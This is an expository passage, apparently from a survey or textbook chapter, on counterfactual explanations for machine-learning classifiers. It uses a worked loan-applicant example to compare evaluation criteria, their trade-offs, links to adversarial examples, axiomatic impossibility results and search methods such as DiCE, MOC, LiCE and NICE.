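A is the closest point on the boundary by $L_2$. B is closest by $L_1$, because each standard deviation of savings adds four points to the score and each one of income adds only three. If income and savings both span five standard deviations in the data, Gower's distance gives the same order as $L_1$. But if the data also include one very high earner, who stretches the range of incomes to ten standard deviations, changes in income count for half as much in Gower's distance. C then becomes the closest of the three, although the applicant and the model are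 the same.

The choice of distance function affects more than proximity. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* notes that every measure it considers except validity and sparsity depends on a distance function, and that researchers usually default to Euclidean or Gower's distance.

### Sparsity

Sparsity concerns how many features change. The usual measure is a count, written as the $L_0$ distance:

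$$\|x - x'\|_0 = \sum_k \mathbf{1}\bigl[x_k \neq x'_k\bigr].$$

The number of changes is 1 for B and 2 for A and C. Fewer changes are usually preferred because people find short explanations easier to understand. Brughmans and colleagues trace this argument to psychological research which found that people can process only five to nine pieces of information at once. That limit is a good reason to shorten an explanation with thirty changes, but it hardly justifies preferring one change to two. Verma and colleagues found no agreed maximum number of changes, though a method by Keane and Smyth allows at most two.

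Counting the changed features also ignores the size of each change. As Brughmans and colleagues point out, a $200 raise and a $10,000 raise each count as one change. And a count is awkward for a gradient search, because it jumps from 0 to 1 however small the change is, leaving no slope to follow. Gradient methods therefore typically use $L_1$ instead, as the 2017 proposal did.

As a result, the same formula appears under two names. *ACE* (2025) reports $L_1$ as sparsity, while *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) reports it as proximity. By *ACE*'s definition, A (2.80) is sparser than C (2.85), although each changes both features. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of explanation evaluation, lists 25 papers under a joint heading, "minimality", and describes $L_1$ as a bridge between proximity and sparsity. It helps to check the formulas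 before comparing sparsity figures from two papers.

*DiCoFlex* (2025) excludes trivial changes by counting a continuous feature as changed only if it moves by more than 5% of its range. If incomes span ten standard deviations, the threshold for income is 0.5, so the record $(0.4, 2.2)$ counts as a change in savings alone. But someone who raised her savings to 2.2 and ignored the change in income would score 8.8, and the bank would refuse her again. The tolerance makes sense for comparing methods, as long as the explanation still mentions the small changes.

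### Plausibility

A plausible counterfactual resembles real data. Verma and colleagues argue that a combination of features unlike any in the training data would be hard to trust and to bring about. Brughmans and colleagues add that plausibility cannot be measured directly, so researchers use proxies for it.

The Mahalanobis distance is a simple proxy. It measures how unusual a combination of values is, given how the features vary together. If $\mu$ is the average record and the matrix $\Sigma$ holds the variances and covariances of the features, its square is

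$$m^2 = (x' - \mu)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1} (x' - \mu).$$

For the bank's two features, with income $a$, savings $b$ and correlation $\rho = 0.8$, this simplifies to

$$m^2 = b^2 + \frac{(a - \rho b)^2}{1 - \rho^2}.$$

The first term is large if the savings are unusual in themselves. The second is large if the income is unusual for a person with those savings, because $\rho b$ is the income the correlation predicts.

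| Candidate | Savings | Predicted income | Actual income | $m^2$ | People at least as unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.60 | 1.28 | 1.20 | 2.58 | 28% |
| B | 2.50 | 2.00 | 0 | 17.4 | 0.02% |
| C | 1.45 | 1.16 | 1.40 | 2.26 | 32% |

The percentages assume that income and savings follow a normal distribution. On that assumption, about one person in 160 has savings of 2.5 or more, and an income of 0 is exactly average. B is so strange because of the combination of the two values, which can't be seen by looking at either feature alone.

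Verma and colleagues list the Mahalanobis distance among the measures of proximity, but measure it from the factual instance rather than the average record. The two distances are the same for this applicant only because she is average, and C is the closest candidate by this measure.

Real data rarely form a single cloud that averages and correlations describe well. Researchers therefore also use measures that can follow more complicated shapes:

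- The average distance from $x'$ to its $k$ nearest training records, $\frac{1}{k}\sum_{z \in N_k(x')} d(x', z)$, where $N_k(x')$ is the set of those records. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* calls this closeness.
- The local outlier factor, which compares how crowded the surroundings of $x'$ are with how crowded the surroundings of its neighbours are. *CONFEX* reduces it to a verdict of +1 for consistent with the data or −1 for implausible, so it would not distinguish between two candidates that both pass.
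- The log-likelihood $\log \hat{p}(x')$ under a generative model, which learns an estimate $\hat{p}$ of how probable different records are. *CEL* uses a neural network for this.
- The reconstruction error, often $\|x' - AE(x')\|_2^2$. An autoencoder, $AE$, is a network that compresses a record and then rebuilds it. If it has trained on real records, it should do badly with records unlike them. *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) measures plausibility in this way.

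These proxies can disagree. Suppose that the bank has a million customers and that twenty of them are heirs with average incomes and savings of about 2.5. B then has twenty close neighbours. With $k = 10$, the average distance to them is small, and B's surroundings are about as crowded as theirs, so the local outlier factor is unremarkable. The estimated density at B can still be very low, because the heirs are such a small fraction of the customers. Whether B is plausible depends on whether plausibility requires many people to be in a similar position or only a few.

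None of the four measures takes account of what happened to the similar people. A counterfactual instance could lie among real records that the bank mostly refused. Van Looveren and Klaise's measure IM1, which Verma and colleagues describe, compares two autoencoders for this reason. One, $AE_t$, has trained on records with the desired output and the other, $AE_o$, on records with the original output:

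$$\text{IM1} = \frac{\|x' - AE_t(x')\|_2^2}{\|x' - AE_o(x')\|_2^2 + \epsilon}.$$

The small number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. A low value means that $x'$ looks more like an accepted applicant than a refused one.

### Actionability

An actionable counterfactual changes only features that the person can change, and only in possible directions. Researchers usually impose this as a constraint on the search. If $F$ is the set of fixed features, such as country of birth, and $U$ the set of features that can only rise, such as age, the permitted inputs are

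$$\mathcal{A}(x) = \{\, x' : x'_k = x_k \text{ for } k \in F, \;\; x'_k \ge x_k \text{ for } k \in U \,\}.$$

A plausible counterfactual can still be impossible to act on. A person ten years younger would be ordinary, but nobody can follow advice to become younger. Conversely, advice to wait until the age of 140, an example from Brughmans and colleagues, changes age in the right direction, but no real person has lived that long.

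Some features can change, but the person cannot change them directly. A credit score, for example, depends on income, debts and repayments. Verma and colleagues mention methods that put such features in a third group, separate from fixed and directly changeable ones. People also differ in what they are willing to change, and *Fair Recourse for All* lets users specify this. If the loan applicant cannot increase her income, B is the only one of the three candidates left.

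The constraint can also make it harder for people to contest a decision. In the 2017 experiments, excluding race from the search would have removed evidence one of the law students could have used. An explainer that serves both aims may need to run with and without the constraint.

Recent benchmarks often do not score actionability. *CEL*, for example, measures validity, proximity, sparsity and plausibility. It claims that this evaluation ensures "actionable" explanations, but none of the four measures tests whether the person could make the changes.

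### Causal consistency

Features also affect one another. Verma and colleagues give the example of a new degree, which takes time to earn, so a counterfactual that adds the degree must also raise the person's age. With a structural causal model, one can state the condition precisely. Each feature that the person does not change directly must satisfy

$$x'_j = g_j\bigl(\mathrm{pa}_j(x'), u_j\bigr),$$

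where $\mathrm{pa}_j(x')$ are the new values of the feature's direct causes, $g_j$ is its equation in the causal model, and $u_j$ is the person's unchanged background factor. Where only a few relations are known, researchers can count how many counterfactuals respect them.

Plausibility doesn't cover causal consistency, because different causes can produce the same correlation. In the loan example, suppose that each standard deviation of extra income causes 0.8 standard deviations of extra savings, which would account for the correlation. If the applicant raises her income by 1.61, her savings rise by 1.29 without any separate effort, and she scores 10. If instead savings affect income, or wealthy parents raise both, a higher income alone may not increase her savings. The Mahalanobis distances are the same in all these cases. If income does cause savings, B is causally consistent despite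 being so unusual, because she could save more without changing her income.

Most methods leave out causal relations because complete causal models are rarely available. In *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Chou, Moreira and colleagues (2021) conclude from a systematic review that algorithms that work with any model lack a causal foundation and tend to provide spurious correlations. That criticism seems too harsh for explanations that only make claims about the model, but it is fair for explanations that people use as advice.

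### Diversity

Diversity is a property of a set of counterfactuals. Its purpose, according to Verma and colleagues, is to make it more likely that the person can reach at least one of them. A common measure for a set of $k$ is the average distance between its members:

$$\text{Diversity} = \frac{2}{k(k-1)} \sum_{i<j} d(x'_i, x'_j).$$

With $L_2$ as the distance, A and C are only 0.25 apart, so the applicant gains little from seeing both. B and C are 1.75 apart and give her a real choice between saving a lot more and raising both income and savings. Counting the features that differ would not distinguish these pairs, because every pair among the three differs in both features.

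Useless options can also produce a high diversity score. The record $(10, -5)$ is on the boundary too, and 11 away from A, but it describes an enormous income and savings far below average. Diversity is therefore informative only alongside the other criteria. Some methods maximise it as a term in the objective, and others set a minimum distance between the counterfactuals.

### Robustness

A robust counterfactual stays valid when the input, the counterfactual or the model changes slightly. Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning*, warn that popular methods have severe robustness problems, which may undermine validity.

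*CONFEX* separates the first two. It calls the effect of small changes in the factual instance "sensitivity". If two nearly identical applicants get very different explanations, the method is sensitive in this sense. It uses "stability" for small changes to the counterfactual instance itself, as when someone carries out the advice only approximately. One way to measure this second kind is the probability

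$$\Pr_{\varepsilon}\bigl[f(x' + \varepsilon) = y'\bigr]$$

for a small random shift $\varepsilon$. For A, B and C it is only one half if shifts in opposite directions are equally likely, because all three lie exactly on a straight boundary. They are equally valid, and equally easy to miss.

The three candidates fare differently if the bank changes its model before the applicant returns. Suppose it retrains the model and both weights become 3.5. Since income and savings usually go together, the old and new scores have a correlation of 0.999, and hardly anyone would notice the change. But C now scores 9.98, A scores 9.80, and B scores only 8.75, because B depended entirely on the weight for savings. This fits earlier work, cited by Brughmans and colleagues, which found that plausible counterfactuals are more likely to remain valid when the model changes. Models trained on the same data tend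 to agree where there are many data points and can differ widely where there are few.

*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* includes an "oracle score", which shows whether two independently trained classifiers both assign the counterfactual to the desired class. The paper describes the score as a measure of plausibility, but it looks more like a test of robustness to a change of model.

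### What the criteria stand in for

None of A, B and C is best by every measure, because the measures favour different directions of change. A single ranking therefore requires deciding how much weight each criterion gets. *ACE* compares methods by combining its measures into one score, with weights of 0.35 for the number of times the method queries the model, 0.25 for $L_2$ distance, 0.15 for $L_1$ distance, and 0.125 each for plausibility and validity. These weights may suit a study of efficient search, but a loan applicant would presumably give validity the most weight.

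Verma and colleagues suggest that a user study would be the gold standard, and report that none of the papers they collected had run one. Proximity, sparsity and plausibility are proxies for what such a study could measure: how much effort the change takes, how easy the explanation is to understand, and whether the person could reach the new state.

Distance is a rough guide to effort. A £10,000 rise in income counts the same as a £10,000 fall, although the fall is much easier to bring about. A change of one standard deviation in savings also counts the same as one in income, even if one is harder to achieve. For an agent that acts over time, two states can have almost the same features and still be many moves apart.

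It is also uncertain whether making few changes makes an explanation easier to understand. Brughmans and colleagues cite studies in which people's preferences depended on the context and some people preferred more complex explanations. Plausibility is judged from data on people's current circumstances, which usually don't record how people reached them. Many people have an income and savings like those in C, but they may have started out with both, while the applicant would have to reach them from the average.

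## Why can the criteria not all be met at once?

Two criteria conflict when no counterfactual instance is best on both. Some conflicts follow from the criteria's definitions and arise with every model, while others come from the data, the model or the distance function and can disappear when these change. The example of the bank that scores income and savings shows most of these conflicts. The applicant is at $(0, 0)$ and needs 10 points. Of her three candidate counterfactuals, $A = (1.2, 1.6)$ is the closest by $L_2$, $B = (0, 2.5)$ is the closest by $L_1$ and the only one that changes a single feature, and $C = (1.40, 1.45)$ is the most plausible.

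### Sparsity and plausibility

A sparse counterfactual can be implausible because it holds most features fixed, whereas correlated features tend to change together in real data. B is implausible because it changes only her savings, and people with high savings usually have high incomes too. Changing only her income would be even less plausible. She would need an income of 3.33, and the squared Mahalanobis distance of that record is 31, compared with 17 for B and 2.3 for C.

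The problem grows when a record contains the same information in several forms. If the bank also stored the applicant's tax and monthly take-home pay, raising only her income would make the three figures inconsistent, so a plausible counterfactual would have to change all three.

Freiesleben suggests that distances that favour sparse changes often preserve the relations between variables in tabular data (data in rows and columns, like the bank's). This seems right when the changed feature is only weakly related to the others, but B breaks the only relation in the bank's data.

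This conflict depends on the data. For an applicant who starts at the average, the income in the most plausible record on the boundary is proportional to $3 + 4\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between income and savings. At $\rho = -0.75$ this is zero, and the most plausible record is B. People with high savings would then tend to have low incomes, so a record with both raised would be even rarer than one with only savings raised. B would still be rare, but no other record on the boundary would be less rare.

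### Sparsity and proximity

Whether these two conflict depends largely on the distance function. Suppose that a linear model gives the features the weights $w$ and that the person needs $t$ more points. The smallest change by $L_2$ is

$$\delta = \frac{t}{\|w\|_2^2}\, w,$$

where $\|w\|_2^2$ is the sum of the squared weights. Every feature with a nonzero weight changes, in proportion to its weight. For the applicant this gives $\frac{10}{25}(3, 4) = (1.2, 1.6)$, which is A. The smallest change by $L_1$ uses only the feature with the largest weight, and gives B. As in the 2017 experiments, $L_2$ spreads the change out and $L_1$ concentrates it.

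The gap widens as the number of features grows. If $n$ features each have a weight of 1, spreading the change evenly gives an $L_2$ distance of $t/\sqrt{n}$, while changing one feature gives a distance of $t$. With 100 features, the sparse counterfactual is ten times as far away. Under $L_1$, both are at distance $t$, so the sparse one is no farther away.

$L_1$ does not always remove the conflict. Suppose another bank approves anyone whose income and savings are both at least 1, and anyone with savings of at least 3 whatever their income. From $(0, 0)$, the nearest accepted record by $L_1$ is $(1, 1)$, which changes both features and is at a distance of 2. The sparsest is $(0, 3)$, which changes only savings but is at a distance of 3. The model's rule causes the conflict here, because it accepts two small changes made together but requires a larger change when only savings changes.

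### Proximity and plausibility

Suppose that a model uses one feature and that the data contain two groups of equal size. The refused group has an average of 0, the accepted group has an average of 6, and both follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. The boundary is at 3. The density of the data, which measures how common values near $x$ are, is

$$p(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\varphi(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\varphi(x - 6),$$

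where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution. A person at 0 has these options, among others:

| Counterfactual value | Distance | Density | Times rarer than at 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.0044 | 45 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.027 | 7.4 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.121 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 6 | 0.199 | 1 |

The nearest value that changes the output, 3, is half as far from the person as the centre of the accepted group, 6, but data are 45 times rarer at 3 than at 6. Between 3 and 6, moving further from the person makes the counterfactual more plausible but less close, so none of these values beats another on both criteria. These values form a Pareto set. Values above 6 are excluded because 6 is both closer and more plausible. The first step past the boundary increases plausibility the most in relative terms, since going from 3 to 4 makes the density six times higher, while going from 5 to 6 raises it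 by only about two thirds.

Dandl, Blesch and colleagues (2024) write in *CountARFactuals* that if all the dense regions of the data are far from the decision boundary, insisting on proximity leads to unrealistic counterfactuals. Good training can produce this situation, because a model that separates two groups with as few errors as possible has to put the boundary in the middle of the gap between them, where data are rarest. In a comparison on 40 datasets, Brughmans and colleagues also report a trade-off between plausibility and proximity.

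The conflict disappears if the groups overlap enough. With averages of 0 and 2 and a boundary at 1, the density of the two groups combined is 0.242 at the boundary and 0.226 at 2, so the nearest counterfactual is also the most plausible. But half of the people near 1 belong to the refused group. If plausibility means resembling the accepted group, there is still a milder conflict, because that group's density at 1 is only 61% of its density at 2.

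A weak measure of plausibility can hide the problem. Some methods use the distance to the nearest record in the data, and Dandl and colleagues point out that a counterfactual can score well while lying in a gap between dense regions. In the example with averages of 0 and 6, a dataset of 2,000 people would have about two within 0.1 of the boundary at 3, so a counterfactual there would probably be close to one of them and appear realistic.

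### Proximity and robustness

A, B and C all score exactly 10. If the bank raises its threshold to 10.5, an applicant who has followed any of the three explanations is refused again. To allow for the rise in advance, she would have to increase the smallest change by $L_2$ distance from 2.0 to 2.1, or the change in savings alone from 2.5 to 2.625.

If the features are continuous, this conflict arises with every model. Let $D$ be the distance from the factual instance $x$ to the nearest valid instance, and suppose that $x'$ stays valid under every shift of size $r$ or less. Starting at $x'$, move a distance $r$ in a straight line towards $x$. The point reached is still valid, so it is at least $D$ away from $x$. Therefore

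$$d(x, x') \ge D + r.$$

A margin of safety of size $r$ always adds at least $r$ to the distance.

Features that change in whole steps can be an exception. At the bank from the first loan example, each open loan lowers the score by 5 points and the threshold is 35. Someone who scores 33 and pays off one loan ends up with 38, which gives her a margin of 3 points without any extra effort.

People who attack models face the same trade-off. Freiesleben cites research that found that inputs farther past the boundary fool a model more reliably and carry over better to other models. Many attackers therefore look for an input that is close enough rather than the closest one.

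For explanations, he sees a drawback in not using the closest instance. If a slightly more distant instance also changes the applicant's gender, which the model ignores, the explanation would mention gender, and she would reasonably conclude that it had affected the decision. A margin that only changes the same features further avoids this mistake but overstates the change needed. If the bank tells the applicant to save 2.625, she cannot tell that 2.5 would have been enough at the time of the decision. The bank could avoid this by giving her both figures.

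The more plausible instance is often also the more robust one, as with C and the retrained loan model. In the two-group example, moving the counterfactual from 3 to 6 makes it more typical and also takes it 3 units past the boundary. The person has to make a larger change, but the same extra distance improves both plausibility and robustness.

### Diversity and proximity

If one counterfactual is closer than all the others, any that are returned with it must be farther away. In the applicant's case, a record on the boundary at a distance $s$ from A is $\sqrt{4 + s^2}$ away from her. C is almost the same as A and only about 0.02 farther from her. B is 1.5 from A and 0.5 farther from her than A is. A record 3 away from A would be 3.6 from her, nearly twice as far as A. A method that minimised only the average distance of its counterfactuals would return several near copies of A.

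Diversity conflicts with proximity unless the different records are equally close to the original. In the first loan example, three quite different records can tie in this way, so the applicant can be given all three.

Diversity helps partly because it raises the chance that a person gets an explanation she can use. Wachter and colleagues note that a single counterfactual may concern data that are correct and that she cannot change, even if changing something else would get her the result she wants. Explanations that change different features are also more likely to include one that she can dispute if she wants to contest the decision. The loss of proximity is smaller than the average distance suggests. As long as the set includes the nearest counterfactual, she can follow it and ignore the rest, so the main drawback for her is having more to read.

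### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model misclassify it, usually with the kind of barely perceptible change that the 2017 article warned about. In a well-known case, an image classifier labelled a 3D-printed turtle as a rifle. An attacker can find such inputs by minimising the same two terms as the 2017 objective. Wachter and colleagues call the result "a counterfactual by a different name".

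A counterfactual image chosen only for proximity can fail to be sparse or to explain anything. A small greyscale picture of a handwritten digit has $28 \times 28 = 784$ pixels. Suppose that all of them affect the score equally, some upwards and some downwards. The nearest image by $L_2$ with a different label then differs in every pixel, but each changes by only 1/784 of the amount needed if only one pixel were altered. A person sees the same digit as before. The altered image is valid and extremely close to the original, but it is not at all sparse, and looking at it does not explain why the label changed.

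Researchers disagree about why models are so easy to fool. Freiesleben reviews several proposals, including that models behave too much like linear ones, that adversarial examples lie where data are rare, and that models rely on real patterns that people do not use. A plausibility term in the objective for finding counterfactuals should exclude many adversarial examples if they lie where data are rare, but it may not if they come from real patterns.

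For a linear model, the two kinds of search can give exactly the same answer. DeepFool, a widely used attack, changes the input by

$$\delta = -\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\, w,$$

where $f(x)$ is the score minus the threshold. For the loan applicant $f(x) = -10$, so the attack produces $(1.2, 1.6)$, which is A again. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, derived the corresponding change for the 2017 method with squared $L_2$ distance. If $\lambda$ is the weight on the distance, it simplifies to

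$$\delta = \frac{t}{\|w\|_2^2 + \lambda}\, w.$$

As $\lambda$ approaches zero, this becomes the DeepFool change. (The paper names a positive value of $\lambda$ at which the two are supposed to coincide, but with that value the formula would leave the applicant on 9.6 points.)

Pawelczyk and colleagues also compared the methods on real data, using logistic regression and neural networks to predict people's incomes and bail decisions. For each person, they ranked the features by how each method changed them, then compared the rankings from an attack and an explanation method. One family of methods follows the model's gradient, and the other searches with a generative model so that the results resemble real data. Average rank correlations, where 1 means the same order, were between 0.90 and 1.00 for methods in the same family and as low as 0.63 for methods in different families.

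Attackers use both families, so plausibility alone does not distinguish a counterfactual from an attack. The set-up favoured similarity between the two, because every method used $L_2$ distance and could change any feature. An explanation method that used $L_1$, or that kept age and race fixed, would presumably have less in common with DeepFool.

Pawelczyk and colleagues ask whether organisations that issue counterfactual explanations are tricking their own models. On Freiesleben's account they need not be, because an adversarial example must be misclassified, whereas a counterfactual may be classified correctly or incorrectly. He imagines a classifier that never makes a mistake. Given an image of a 3, one could still look for the nearest image that the classifier labels as a 9. That image would be a counterfactual but not an adversarial example, since it really would show a 9. A lesser difference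 is that his strict definition requires a counterfactual to be as close as possible to the original input, whereas an adversarial example only has to be close enough.

Freiesleben reports that Kieran Browne and Ben Swift regard counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples as mathematically the same, and distinguish them by whether people can put the features into words, as they can with incomes but not with pixels. He replies that some researchers have produced image counterfactuals that seem meaningful, and that attackers also target tabular data, sometimes by changing features that experts consider irrelevant. In his example, a loan applicant gets approved by claiming to have two more pets than she does, which the bank is unlikely to check.

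The experiments and Freiesleben's argument are compatible. Pawelczyk and colleagues compare what the algorithms return, while Freiesleben classifies the results by their true labels, which the algorithms do not use. A is therefore an adversarial example if someone with that income and those savings would not repay the loan. In that case, the explanation is still true of the model, but it also exposes an error in the model.

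### Impossibility theorems

Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, prove limits of a different sort. They treat an explanation $E$ as a set of feature values, such as "income £45,000", and an explainer as a rule that assigns a set of explanations to every instance $x$ of every classifier. They then define nine axioms, which are properties that an explainer may have:

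- Success: every instance gets at least one explanation.
- Non-triviality: no explanation is empty.
- Equivalence: instances with the same output get the same explanations.
- Feasibility: $E$ contains only values that $x$ already has.
- Coreness: $E$ contains only values that all instances with the same output as $x$ share.
- Novelty: $E$ contains only values that $x$ does not have.
- Weak validity: putting the values in $E$ into $x$ changes the output.
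- Strong validity: every instance that contains the values in $E$ has a different output from $x$.
- Sceptical validity: if the features in $E$ all take other values and the rest of $x$ stays the same, the output changes, whatever the new values are.

None of these is proximity, sparsity or plausibility, so the theorems do not prove any trade-off between those three. "Feasibility" also differs from actionability. An applicant's country of birth is feasible in this sense because it is in her record, although she can never change it.

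The main theorem lists seven combinations of axioms that no explainer can satisfy. One is success, feasibility and weak validity. Success requires $x$ to have an explanation $E$, and feasibility requires $x$ to already have every value in $E$. Putting those values into $x$ therefore leaves $x$ and its output unchanged, so weak validity fails. For example, an applicant can learn from "your income is £30,000" which feature to change, but inserting £30,000 into her record changes nothing.

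Another impossible combination is success, novelty and strong validity. The exclusive-or of two features shows why. Each feature is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 when they differ:

| First feature | Second feature | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

To explain the output for $(0, 0)$ with new values only, one can say that the first feature is 1, that the second is 1, or that both are. The instance $(1, 1)$ fits all of these descriptions and also has the output 0. No set of new values therefore guarantees a different output. (Amgoud and Cooper prove this result with another classifier.)

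The same table shows that success, non-triviality, novelty and equivalence cannot all hold. Since $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$ have the same output, equivalence requires them to have the same explanations. But any value that is new to one already belongs to the other, so they could share only the empty explanation.

These results do not apply to the usual methods for finding nearest counterfactuals. In the exclusive-or example, setting the first feature to 1 turns $(0, 0)$ into $(1, 0)$ and changes the output. This explanation satisfies novelty because it uses a new value, and weak validity because putting that value into the instance changes the output. Amgoud and Cooper show that success, novelty and weak validity are compatible, and that methods which pick the nearest instance by some distance, including the 2017 method, satisfy novelty and weak validity.

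Such methods cannot always provide a guarantee that holds whatever the other features are. Savings of 2.5 are enough for the loan applicant because her income is average, but someone with the same savings and an income of −1 would score 7, which is too low for approval. If nobody's income were below −2, savings of 4 would guarantee approval for everyone, but would add 1.5 to the distance. With the exclusive-or, no increase in distance can provide such a guarantee.

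The requirement that explanations be short can also conflict with the requirement that they always exist. In one of Amgoud and Cooper's examples, a classifier chooses an outing from the temperature and a friend's favourite activity. It picks the beach whenever the weather is hot, and otherwise the mountain or the cinema. "If it had not been hot" explains every choice of the beach and covers both of the other temperatures. Explanations that name new circumstances, such as "if it had been mild", always exist, but there are eight that guarantee a choice other than the beach. No explanation of the short kind covers every choice of the mountain, because those instances have no value in common. Amgoud and Cooper conclude that the short kind seems to suit people better when it exists. They base this on earlier research into people's preference for concise explanations, and did not test it themselves.

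Actionability can also conflict with success, as Amgoud and Cooper note in discussing criteria outside their nine axioms. If the applicant can raise neither her income nor her savings, no change within her power gets her the loan. An explainer restricted to changes she can make therefore returns no explanation, although A, B and C still correctly describe what the bank would have accepted.

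## How do search methods choose among the criteria, and at what cost?

Usually no counterfactual instance is best on every criterion, so a search program has to favour some criteria over others. Its developer can weight the criteria, rank them by priority, or have the program return several instances and let the user choose. For the applicant at $(0, 0)$, who needs 10 points from her income and savings, these approaches lead to different choices among $A = (1.2, 1.6)$, $B = (0, 2.5)$ and $C = (1.40, 1.45)$.

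### Weighted sums

The 2017 objective adds a distance to a penalty for missing the desired output, so a developer who cares about another criterion can simply add a term for it. DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations), which Mothilal and colleagues published in 2020, does this for diversity. It looks for $k$ instances at once by minimising

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i} \text{loss}\bigl(f(x'_i), y'\bigr) + \frac{\lambda_1}{k}\sum_{i} d(x'_i, x) - \lambda_2 \det K, \qquad K_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + d(x'_i, x'_j)}.$$

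The determinant of $K$ rewards sets whose members differ from each other. For two instances at a distance $d$, it equals $1 - 1/(1+d)^2$, which is 0 if they are identical and approaches 1 as they move apart. The search starts from $k$ random records and moves them together along the gradient. Finally, it restores original feature values where doing so preserves the desired output.

A, B and C have the same score, so the choice between pairs depends only on distance and diversity. Measured by $L_2$, the pair A and C has an average distance of 2.01 and a diversity of 0.36, while the pair A and B has 2.25 and 0.84. The formula ranks A and B higher once $\lambda_2$ is more than about half of $\lambda_1$. The developer has to choose that ratio, because no fact about the applicant or the bank determines it.

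A weighted sum can also miss reasonable compromises. In the earlier example with two groups, the refused group is centred on 0, the accepted group on 6, and the boundary is at 3. A method that minimises the distance minus $w$ times the density returns 3 for small $w$. When $w$ passes about 14.5, the answer jumps to about 5.6. No weight produces 4 or 5, although no other value beats either of them on both criteria. If the method uses the logarithm of the density instead, the jump is smaller, from 3 to about 4.2.

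### One criterion after another

Growing spheres, which Laugel and colleagues proposed in 2017, deals with the criteria one at a time, so it needs no weights. It draws random points in a ball around the factual instance. If any of them gets the other output, it shrinks the ball until none does. It then searches successively larger shells around the ball until it finds a point with the other output. Finally, it resets the changed features to their original values one at a time, starting with the smallest change, and stops before the output reverts.

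For the applicant, the expanding search ends close to A. Resetting her income, the smaller change, would leave her at $(0, 1.6)$ with a score of 6.4, so the method stops and keeps both changes. It never considers B, because reaching B would mean raising her savings further, and the last stage only undoes changes. If the search also changed a feature that the model ignores, such as the applicant's gender in Freiesleben's example, the last stage would undo that change.

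The method therefore prioritizes validity, then proximity, then whatever sparsity it can add without sacrificing either. It does not account for plausibility, because it does not use the data. Brughmans and colleagues note that it handles only numerical features. The developer has to choose how many points to draw and how thick to make the shells. With many features, a random sample can easily miss the nearest point.

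### A set of undominated options

One record dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. None of A, B and C dominates another on $L_2$ distance, number of changes and Mahalanobis distance. The record $(2, 1)$ also scores 10, but A dominates it because A is closer and more typical, with the same number of changes. Multi-objective search drops dominated records and returns the rest.

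The best-known version, MOC, dates from 2020. Dandl, Hofheinz and colleagues (2023), in *counterfactuals*, describe how it works in an account of their software package for the programming language R. MOC treats validity, proximity, sparsity and plausibility as four separate objectives and imitates evolution:

- It creates a population of candidate records, for example by sampling feature values from the observed ranges and then randomly resetting some of them to the original.
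- It recombines and mutates the candidates, and again resets some features to keep the changes few.
- It ranks old and new candidates by which ones dominate which, and breaks ties in favour of candidates that lie far from the others.
- It keeps the best and repeats, until it reaches a set number of rounds or the population stops improving.

The user weighs the criteria only after seeing the options. The developer can hold constant any features that must not change, and has to decide how to treat invalid candidates, which miss the target output. For example, the factual instance gets the wrong output, but no other record can dominate it because it has a distance of zero and no changes. MOC has an optional penalty for invalid candidates.

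The drawback for the user is the length of the list. The 2024 paper by Dandl and colleagues describes a batch of Taiwanese coffee, grown at 800 metres, that a model rates as bad. A related method returns twelve undominated alternatives. Two change only the altitude, to about 953 and 965 metres. Another changes the country to Colombia and the altitude to 1,736 metres, along with the bean variety, moisture and harvest year. A grower might learn something from the whole list, but would have to work out alone which entries are worth considering.

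### A minimum likelihood

A developer can also require plausibility and minimise distance among the records that meet that requirement. Němeček, Pevný and Mareček (2024) do this in *Generating Likely Counterfactuals Using Sum-Product Networks* with a method called LiCE. LiCE uses mixed-integer optimisation, a technique for problems that combine continuous quantities with yes/no choices. Given enough time, a solver of this kind can prove that no better answer exists.

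The likelihood comes from a sum-product network. Such a network might divide the bank's customers into groups by wealth, so that income and savings are roughly independent within each group. It then multiplies the probabilities of the two features in each group and adds the products, weighted by group size. Real networks repeat these two steps in many layers and can also handle categories such as occupation.

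The solver accepts only linear conditions. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, but the logarithm of a sum over groups is not linear. LiCE replaces it with the largest term. If $z_1, \dots, z_m$ are the weighted log-likelihoods from $m$ groups, then

$$\max_a z_a \;\le\; \log \sum_a e^{z_a} \;\le\; \max_a z_a + \log m,$$

so each such step underestimates the true value by at most $\log m$. On three datasets the average error for the whole network was at most 0.53, or about 3% of the log-likelihood.

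One version of LiCE requires every counterfactual to be at least as likely as the median record in the training data. Another sets no minimum and instead adds the likelihood to the objective with a small weight. A requirement is easier to explain than a weight, but it can rule out every counterfactual. Even C, which is almost the most typical record that the bank would accept, is more unusual than 68% of the bank's customers. If the bank required records to be at least as typical as the median customer's, the applicant would get no explanation.

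### Real people as a starting point

NICE, the method of Brughmans and colleagues, first finds the most similar training record that has the desired output and that the model classified correctly. It then tries copying each feature that differs from that record into the factual instance, one at a time, keeps the change that gives the highest reward, and repeats until the output changes. In the worst case it copies every differing feature and reaches the training record itself, so it always finds an answer. It needs only the model's outputs and works with any classifier.

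The developer chooses the reward that NICE uses. For sparsity, it is the gain in the model's score per changed feature, and for proximity, the gain per unit of distance. For plausibility, it is the gain multiplied by the fall in an autoencoder's reconstruction error. In an example with census data, the model predicts that a divorced saleswoman of 52, who works 60 hours a week and has no capital gains, earns less than $50,000. The nearest person with the other prediction is 54, works 50 hours and has capital gains of $5,178. When NICE optimises sparsity or proximity, it copies only the capital gains. When it optimises plausibility, it also copies the age, presumably because people with such gains tend to be older.

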